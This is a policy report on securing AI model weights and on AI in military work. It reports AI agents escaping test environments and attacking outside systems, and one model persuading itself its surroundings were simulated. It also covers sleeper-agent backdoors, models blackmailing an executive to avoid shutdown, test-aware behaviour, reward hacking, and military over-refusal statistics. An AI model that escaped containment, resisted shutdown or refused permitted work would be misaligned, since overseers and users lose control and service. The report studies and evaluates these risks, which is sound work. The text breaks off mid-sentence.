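Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows how quickly such estimates can change. In May 2026, after initial discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much they would slow down its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security they would need. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the intended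 weights, which could reveal tampering. This research is meant to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic is doing it without waiting for government funding. That counts in the companies' favour, although only Anthropic has reported the results.

### AI agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an investigation by METR, the independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, trying to work out how to get past the test.

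On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were taking hacking tests in another company's test environment, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The environment was meant to have no internet connection, but it was misconfigured. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic suspects that they kept believing this despite evidence to the contrary. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, one model, Mythos 5, recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated.

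These were containment failures in which no human attacker was trying to steal anything, so they are only indirect evidence of how well companies protect their weights. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in its three incidents, and a company probably guards the servers that hold its weights more closely than it guards a test environment.

Even so, some of the weaknesses would matter against a thief. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The letter from Rep. Casar's office says that Anthropic also took about three months to detect the earliest incident, in April, and began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's case is closer to a test of security engineering, because its models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown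 flaw. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers know of such flaws or are already inside.

In another incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, was exposed for about two weeks without filters to block biological misuse. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors were not state hackers, and Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026. It then contained the incident within 90 minutes.

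### How the companies responded

OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack alongside METR's. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models and made several changes before resuming them. A new classifier looks for models that try to escape from a test or unexpectedly reach the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to better isolated computers. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to first have the model try to break out under close supervision. It planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

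In April 2026, before it knew about the break-ins, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In its largest shift of staff, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

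This is some of the best evidence that a company will spend heavily on security when it has something valuable to lose. But the work left gaps. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of the records from most tests, and only after the tests finished. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, notes that monitoring of past activity still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

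The incidents also led to research that could serve both alignment and security. Anthropic suspected that its models had learned reckless habits from flawed training tasks, in which they could earn a high score by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks and then put it in simulated versions of recent incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several released Anthropic models, misbehaved less. Fixing training tasks is ordinary alignment work that also makes models more useful, and here it appears to make them easier to contain. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause.

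### Could governments do this work themselves?

Governments lack much of what the companies have. NNSA could test Claude only because Anthropic supplied it, and the executive order depends on developers volunteering their models. The companies also own or rent most of the computing power for the largest models, and employ many of the people who know how to train and run them. Even a defence laboratory with the country's best codebreakers might not know which connections to a model's servers it could cut without stopping the service.

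The usual government method of guarding secrets also fits AI products poorly. An agency can keep Top Secret files on an isolated network and let a few cleared people read them. A company has to let millions of customers use its model over the internet while preventing any of them from copying it. RAND's proposed hardware would help companies do both, but somebody who runs such a service would have to help design it.

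Government testers can also lose control of a model. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access this time, and it was running without its usual safeguards, as in the other tests. AISI's expertise in attacking safeguards was not enough to prevent these actions.

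Protection against the most capable states will therefore probably have to be joint work, as it was when civilian cryptographers designed AES and NSA checked the products that used it for classified information. Early work includes an essay for IFP, a policy institute, which grew out of *Securing AI Model Weights* and calls for a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level. This will be a much larger project than the nuclear classifier, for which the government mainly had to supply testers and a list. RAND expected some of the necessary changes, including changes to how companies build data centres, to take years, so they would have to begin well before there is a model that a leading state would make it a top priority to steal.

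## Do safeguards built for the public suit military and intelligence users?

A safeguard built for the public can fail military users even when it works as intended. Suppose an army intelligence officer asks a commercial model how a terrorist group hides its roadside bombs, so that patrols can spot them. The developer trained the model to refuse such questions from the public, and the model can't verify that the officer has a good reason to ask. The refusal might be right for the public, but it leaves the patrol worse informed.

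*Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, argues that military buyers should treat alignment as a separate problem from ordinary reliability, though the two are related.

### Authorised secrecy, deception and force

Developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Military and intelligence work can require exceptions to all three. A model may have to withhold information from a user who lacks the right clearance, help deceive an enemy about where an attack will come, or help plan the use of force. But it must still be honest with its own commanders and must not help with an unlawful strike. The right behaviour depends on who is asking and what that person has authority to do. Withers and his co-authors therefore doubt that current alignment methods will transfer directly to this work.

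They also expect war to expose faults that tests miss, and illustrate this with a simple game. Researchers trained an AI agent to get through an obstacle course and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned "go right", which had earned the same reward as "get the coin" throughout its training. A more skilful agent with the same fault would have reached the wrong place faster. A military system could likewise learn a rule that matches its orders in every exercise but not in its first real battle. Wars are full of unfamiliar situations, and an enemy will try to create more.

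Withers and his co-authors accept that AI companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment. But the companies compete on visible measures of performance, with hundreds of billions of dollars in market value at stake. CNAS thinks this makes it hard for companies to move scarce staff and computing power to problems that may appear only later. It also thinks outsiders can't easily judge whether a company is doing enough.

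### Which claims have experiments behind them

CNAS has good evidence that models can be misaligned in ways ordinary tests don't reveal. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that passed standard safety tests, and the models' hidden behaviour survived further safety training. In another experiment, leading models with email access in a simulated company regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers accepted that such a combination of incentives was unlikely in real use. OpenAI found a milder problem in conversations that resembled real use, where GPT-5 sometimes gave users invented facts or sources that its own written reasoning contradicted.

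Tests may also understate the problem. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

None of these experiments took place in a military setting, and CNAS acknowledges that there has been "only limited research" into whether such settings make misalignment more likely. Its claim that they do is an inference. It is reasonable to expect the mechanism demonstrated in the coin game to matter in war, but nobody knows how much. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them. There is some evidence that fiction in training data affects behaviour, but applying that finding to weapons systems is speculative.

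The claim about underfunding is based on reasoning about incentives, not on spending data. Delaney and colleagues' counts of papers support the claim for multi-agent safety, but not for popular alignment topics such as human feedback.

### How often do models refuse soldiers' questions?

The conflict between public safeguards and military work is easier to measure because researchers can count refusals. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The main author of the questions had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common among soldiers and likely to make a model refuse.

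The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and a language model then judged whether the answer was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The table shows selected results. Evasions, blank answers and admissions of ignorance make up the remainder.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
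| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.2 is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1, but it answered a third as many questions. Greater general ability evidently doesn't enable a model to recognise a legitimate military request.

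FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if buyers think ordinary ones are unsuitable. The company hasn't released the 221 questions, so outsiders can't easily judge how many a public chatbot ought to answer. Because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, the percentages don't show how often models refuse soldiers' everyday requests. If such questions made up one in 20 of a unit's requests, and GPT-5.2 answered everything else, it would refuse just under 5% of the total.

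A second test gives almost the opposite impression. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The researchers are at Virginia Tech, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work. One question concerned an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer was that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions.

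No model refused more than 1.7% of these questions, and most refused none. GPT-5 Mini, which had refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions, answered all of these. The difference is probably due to the questions themselves. Johns and colleagues checked theirs to avoid violent content, and choosing between three statements of a rule is very different from helping with an operation. Even so, a few models seemed to react to words such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

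Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in this test. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, so even the best models misstated about one rule in 20. The models tended to do worst on moral judgement and the treatment of prisoners. Removing every refusal would not fix these errors, and a soldier may notice a refusal more easily than a confident mistake about the law.

Refusals in real use have been documented, but not how often they happen. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to the PJ Media opinion article *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records also describe Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages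 about violence.

### Versions built for government

Anthropic's main response was Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Much of what the public knows about the models' safeguards comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the facts that neither side disputed.

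On commercial Claude, software monitors for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it records a risk score for each prompt but can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage rules are also looser. By January 2026, the Pentagon's rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's involvement. Anthropic can't enforce these bans through software, because it can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

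The Pentagon receives whatever safeguards Anthropic trained into the model, but not the account monitoring that Anthropic used to catch hackers using Claude for spying in 2025. If a disloyal analyst misused Claude Gov, the Pentagon or its contractors would have to detect it.

EdgeRunner instead adapts open-weight models, and its results show that military training doesn't necessarily stop a civilian model from refusing military questions. EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b trained further for military use, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, against 97.0% for the original. EdgeRunner Medium, built from the French model Mistral Small, refused only 33.8%. The study didn't test the original Mistral model, so the lower rate may have little to do with EdgeRunner's training.

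### Making behaviour depend on authority

Developers could train one model to behave differently for different users instead of maintaining separate models. Leading companies already write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority. A specification might put the developer's fixed limits first, then the instructions of the organisation that runs the system, then those of the individual user. An army could then authorise its planners to ask for false radio messages meant for the enemy, but the model would still have to refuse a planner's request for a false report to a superior.

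CNAS presents specifications as a promising response to the military problem but reports no test of how reliably models follow them in military work. It is hard to keep behaviour that is right in one setting from spreading to others. Research on cheating, including Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks, suggests that such spread can happen. But in another study, when researchers told models during training that exploiting such flaws was acceptable, wider misbehaviour didn't follow. Permission therefore seems to affect what a model learns from an act. This is mildly encouraging for authorised deception, although cheating on a programming task is very different from deceiving an enemy.

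Specifications also give an adversary a reason to forge authority, much as the hackers who used Claude for spying lied about their purpose. A military system can use passwords and separate networks to check identities before anyone reaches the model, which should stop most impostors. The model would still have to judge whether a genuine officer's request fell within that officer's powers, and recognise that an order hidden in a captured document carried no authority.

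### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had previously accepted both bans and had cleared the company to support Top Secret projects under them.

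Anthropic's case was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In surveillance work, the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results alone might not have ended the dispute.

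The Defense Department saw Anthropic's restrictions as a danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable when he met with it in February 2026, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Michael later said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception.

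On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

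In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training restrictions into it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

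The two courts described Anthropic's power over Claude differently, but the descriptions are compatible. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon has already installed. Anthropic could still train a restriction into the next one. The Pentagon tests new models before using them and might catch such a change, but it could easily miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full appeals court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

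The rulings concern procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. They do show that a supplier and a military customer can disagree about whether the same refusal is a safeguard or a defect. The supplier would welcome more research on making refusals robust, but it would worry the customer.

### Testing for a defined use

Anthropic and the Pentagon both assumed that a commercial model could be a sound basis for much military work. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) question that assumption in *Mind the Gap*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West are at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They complain that the debate about AI and national security has fixated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for surveillance and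 finding targets.

The AI Now Institute argues that AI systems can't be assessed without reference to a particular job, and that the usual evaluations are too narrow, or irrelevant, for uses where failures kill people. In such fields, engineers make a specific claim about what a system will do and in which conditions, then look for evidence that could prove it false. A company may test whether its model helps people make a biological weapon, or pay outsiders to attack its safeguards, but neither exercise measures how often the model would mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher at dusk.

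The Pentagon's long-standing safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to list the ways a particular system could cause an accident and rate each by severity and likelihood. They reduce the risks, preferably by changing the design, and an official with the right authority decides whether to accept what remains. Suppose a targeting aid misidentifies one image in 1,000, and the people who check its work catch 90% of the errors. If it handles 50,000 images a month, it will make 50 errors and five will get through. An official can consider who would be harmed and decide whether five errors a month is tolerable for that use. A score of 95% on a general test of military law doesn't provide any of these figures.

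In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. CNAS says that incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. They can't do that with a large neural network, so the likelihood of each failure is much harder to estimate. The estimate is even less reliable if the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test.

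Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models bring new weaknesses into defence systems. Military versions are often built on publicly available models, so an enemy can study those models and practise attacks on them, much as researchers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo. Attackers can sometimes extract training data by asking a model questions. The data may include personal details of soldiers and civilians, which an enemy could use to find targets. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that militaries may need to insulate their AI from commercial models altogether. The AI Now Institute goes further and sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until there is better evidence that it is safe.

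Insulation is more practical for some jobs than for others. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a narrow model built for one military purpose can outperform a general one at that task. This is a good argument for using a narrow model to recognise vehicles, but a weaker one for reading captured files in a dozen languages, where a commercial model is useful because of its breadth. For such work, CNAS recommends that agencies keep using commercial models but distrust them. It wants agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, test models in realistic copies of military networks, and run exercises in which a team plays the part of a model working against its operators.

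### The risk of moving too slowly

The Department of Defense disagrees with this kind of caution and sees delay as the greater danger. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, the department set out to create an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth also ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

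The argument for the department's urgency is serious. China's armed forces are trying to build language models into their command and intelligence systems. An army may lose soldiers if its analysts don't reach a vital report in time, and an imperfect model may still do better than an exhausted person. CNAS itself calls the urgency appropriate.

The argument for early use is stronger for some jobs than others. If a model summarises a captured document badly, an analyst can go back to the original, and the army learns something about the model's limits. But nobody can reverse an attack on the wrong building. Early use also exposes ordinary faults better than hidden ones. An agent trained to reach a coin may instead learn to "go right". It will perform perfectly for as long as the coin stays where it was in training, and commanders will trust it with more because of its record.

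CNAS also disputes that speed and alignment conflict. Until recently, armed forces limited their use of AI mainly because the models weren't good enough. As the models improve, commanders will gain most by giving them wider access to secret data, command systems and the internet, but commanders can do that safely only if they have good reason to trust the models. If CNAS is right, a department that neglects alignment will later have to choose between holding back its best systems and using them without knowing whether they will follow orders.

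## What have governments funded to fill the gap, and has it helped?

Armed forces that lack good reasons to trust their AI can ask governments to fund research that companies neglect. This funding is justified only if it produces work that companies would not have done, or not soon enough, and that the people who face adversaries can adopt. A ministry that pays a university to make chatbots better at following instructions fails the first condition, because companies do that anyway. A ministry that pays for an excellent detector of sabotaged models fails the second if no agency ever installs it.

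Some invented figures show how much the two conditions matter. If companies would have done half of a $40 million programme themselves, and users adopt a quarter of the rest, the government has bought

$40 million × 0.5 × 0.25 = $5 million

of new work that somebody uses. Papers, software and datasets are easier to count, but a programme can produce plenty of them without protecting anyone.

### AI Forge and the claim of underfunding

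AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. In the programme's research agenda, *AI Forge* (June 2026), DARPA argues that some national security problems are "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer companies no immediate commercial payoff. The agenda draws on a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the main problems. It covers five challenges each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

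Two of the robustness challenges are especially far from ordinary commercial work. One concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. Suppose a drone's recognition software updates itself every night from the day's pictures. An enemy could put a particular marking on harmless lorries for weeks, until the software learned to ignore anything that carried it, and then paint the marking on missile launchers. A company that retrains its model every few months can test each version before releasing it, but DARPA thinks this is often too slow for a fast-changing conflict. It wants methods that distinguish ordinary change from deliberate deception and remove what the model learned from the deception without retraining the whole model.

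The other concerns groups of AI agents that have to cooperate after an enemy has taken over some of them. A captured scout drone might report a clear road where there is a minefield. Computer scientists worked out in the early 1980s when ordinary computers can reach agreement in such conditions. If messages carry no signatures, *n* computers can agree despite *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

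so four computers can cope with one traitor, but three can't. AI agents add a difficulty, because a traitor's message may also persuade an honest agent to misbehave. DARPA wants groups that detect and isolate the traitor and still complete their main task.

The other robustness challenges are closer to what companies need, since they also worry about poisoned training data and persistent attackers. But few companies need a robustness test that a military official could rely on to certify a weapon.

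DARPA has an interest in the claim of underfunding, because it justifies DARPA's budget. The companies at the workshop also stood to gain, since universities would do research for them at public expense. The companies' agreement suggests that the problems are real, but it doesn't show how much they already spend on them. Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers supports the claim that research on groups of agents is underfunded. It gives less support to the same claim about interpretability, a popular subject at the companies. However, DARPA wants explanations that a military operator could act on, and most company research doesn't aim at that.

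The programme also relies on the companies. DARPA hopes that early public research will reduce the risk enough for the companies to invest in the same problems later. In its pitch, DARPA offers them help from university researchers and a chance to "expand national security credibility". AI Forge therefore fits the weak form of the spillover argument. Civilian companies supply the models and much of the expertise, while public money directs some of the research towards needs that the companies' customers don't have.

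AI Forge has a budget of $40 million, according to a Department of War announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. That is a fifth of the value of the largest contracts the Pentagon was negotiating with individual AI labs in 2025. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum that connects the participants, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads. The whole budget would pay for about 26 projects of that size, or fewer than two per challenge. Each project lasts 12 months, and teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which makes the defences easier to adopt but also lets adversaries study them.

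Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's first call. The forum's website lists 129 institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. It also lists no open challenges, so its counters may be out of date. AI Forge is too new for anyone to know whether it helps.

### GARD and SABER

In February 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack and better ways to test them (DARPA, 2019). Researchers had altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, and most defences worked only against the particular attack they were designed for.

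According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, the researchers produced four things that anyone can use:

- Armory, software for testing defences against known attacks in realistic scenarios
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object-recognition software
- a set of deliberately simple defences from Google, on which people can practise finding flaws.

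GARD wasn't solely responsible for all of these. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that the toolbox had begun outside the programme, which then paid to improve it. Google and IBM also took part, so the public money reached companies that already had some interest in the subject. That doesn't make the spending wasteful, because a shared testbed helps everyone and no single company gains much by maintaining one. But it is hard to know how much of the work would have happened without GARD.

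In March 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for the rest of the Defense Department. The department had requested $10 million for GARD for that financial year and nothing for the next, because the work was ending. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports Turek's claim that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but he named no vehicle, weapon or intelligence system that used them. The transfer is a step towards adoption, but users in the field may still never receive the tools.

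DARPA later set up a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because little was known about attacks on AI outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had usually attacked AI with full control of the data and access to the system's inner workings. A sticker that hides a tank from a camera in a laboratory might fail in rain or from a different angle. An enemy might also do more damage than laboratory tests suggest by combining the sticker with hacking or jamming. DARPA concluded that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

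DARPA's SABER program aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, it will assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years. Companies are unlikely to do this testing for civilian customers, and they can't do it without access to military equipment.

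The work is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. Even if SABER never invents a defence, it could be useful for showing commanders which attacks work in practice. It might also find that some much-studied attacks hardly matter on a battlefield, which would weaken the case for more research on them.

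### TrojAI and hidden sabotage

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a programme called TrojAI on a different problem, trojans. A trojan is a behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or a mark on a picture. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

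The programme ran as a series of contests. NIST and other testers built clean and sabotaged models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The testers then ran the software on models the teams had never seen. One score was the chance that a detector would rate a random sabotaged model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

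Two approaches worked best. In weight analysis, software looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. This is fast, but it becomes less reliable as models grow. In trigger inversion, software tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave in a consistent way. This needs far more computation but did better on larger models.

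The testers also tried the detectors on trojans that don't always work when triggered. These may be enough for a saboteur, since many users will eventually supply the trigger often enough for it to work. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in score of less than 0.05. They did worse on large language models, where four detectors had scored a perfect 1 when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores of those four varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a perfect score on the original test didn't guarantee success against less reliable trojans.

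In another experiment, a good result depended on knowledge that a defender lacks. Researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on a model's internal numbers to recognise when a trojan was active. Their median score was 0.993. But training them required examples containing the trigger, and an army that has received a sabotaged model doesn't know what the trigger is. The probes' average score also fell from 0.998 to 0.865 when the saboteur had trained the model to produce the harmful text later, rather than immediately after the trigger.

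TrojAI's main findings about defence are discouraging. Researchers could reduce the effect of a trojan but couldn't be sure they had removed it. A detector built for pictures often needed major changes before it worked on text. Clean models also learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which could look like sabotage and set off false alarms. Reese and colleagues say that the variety of possible triggers in today's large language models makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme didn't cover AI agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than seven billion parameters.

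These results are still useful, because an agency that knows there is no reliable way to clean a sabotaged model has a reason to control who trains it, keep records of its origin and limit what it can do. The programme also started before language models became a large business, when companies had less reason to study the problem. Its work on large language models still depended on civilian technology, and became possible only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. By then companies were starting related work themselves, and Anthropic's researchers published their sleeper-agent experiments in 2024.

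There is less evidence of adoption for IARPA's program, TrojAI. Reese and colleagues write that its datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but that they had hoped to involve more outside researchers. In their chapter on commercial and governmental impact, they warn about sabotage but name no company or agency that uses the detectors. Intelligence agencies may be using them in secret, so this omission is only weak evidence that nobody does.

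### British grants, and what counts as success

The UK AI Security Institute tests models and also funds outside research. Its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 the UK government put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Company money makes it harder to say that the research would not have happened without government funding. But the institute can support theoretical work that no company would prioritize, and share the results with all of them. The scheme is mainly about alignment, so it will help against thieves or military opponents only where those problems overlap with alignment.

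| Programme | What it has produced | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | Testing software, a library, a dataset and practice defences | Some tools went to the Pentagon's AI office |
| TrojAI | Detectors, test models and findings about their limits | Researchers use the datasets, but the final report names no user of the detectors |
| SABER | Contracts for attack tools and field tests | Too early |
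| AI Forge | A research agenda and a forum of universities | Too early |
| UK Alignment Project | Grants for research | Too early |

Slow adoption is a familiar problem for defence research. Albon (2025) reported in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that DARPA was still pressing the armed forces to adopt resilient software tools it had developed in recent years. The Department of War also admits that it has trouble judging its own research. A departmental review found that counts of activities and rates of spending don't measure what a group of research projects achieves, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The department is now testing measures of results in a small pilot.

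### Who should choose the topics?

Statistical studies of defence research compare ways of funding it, though they can't show whether TrojAI was worthwhile. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) examines US Air Force grants to small companies. For a conventional grant, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. Under a newer scheme that ran alongside, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

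Better companies are more likely to win grants, so simply comparing winners with losers would not show the grants' effect. The researchers therefore focused on applicants who scored just above or just below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 points, a company with 71 is probably much like one with 69, so a later difference between many companies on either side is likely to come from the grant. They measured adoption by whether a company later won a military contract outside the grant programme.

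Winning an open grant made such contracts more likely and increased commercial innovation. Winning a conventional grant had no measurable benefit for either, but it made the company more likely to win further conventional grants. Open topics attracted younger companies with less experience of defence work, though the researchers present evidence that openness itself also helped.

This is a reason not to direct security research too closely from the centre. Officials may specify a product that nobody wants, or miss a use that a company sees for its own technology. But open grants are likely to work best where a company already has something it could sell to both civilian and military customers, which is also where the spillover argument is strongest. If no customer has ever asked for software that recognises false radar echoes, perhaps no company will propose it. A conventional project could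 also answer a narrow military question without leading to a contract, and that would not count as adoption in the study.

AI Forge is a compromise between the two approaches, since officials choose the challenges and university teams propose how to meet them. The Air Force results suggest AI Forge should keep the challenges broad and connect each team with a possible military user early. But those results come from small companies, and universities have fewer reasons to turn research into something a military unit can buy.

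*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether public research money replaces private spending, which economists call crowding out. It covers the amount of research, not the choice of topics, and uses data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The paper therefore uses changes in defence research budgets, which often happen for political or military reasons. For instance, a rise after a terrorist attack sends more money to aerospace whether or not civilian demand for aircraft is growing.

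They found crowding in. When government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about 4.3%. In dollars, the effect depends on how much each side was spending already:

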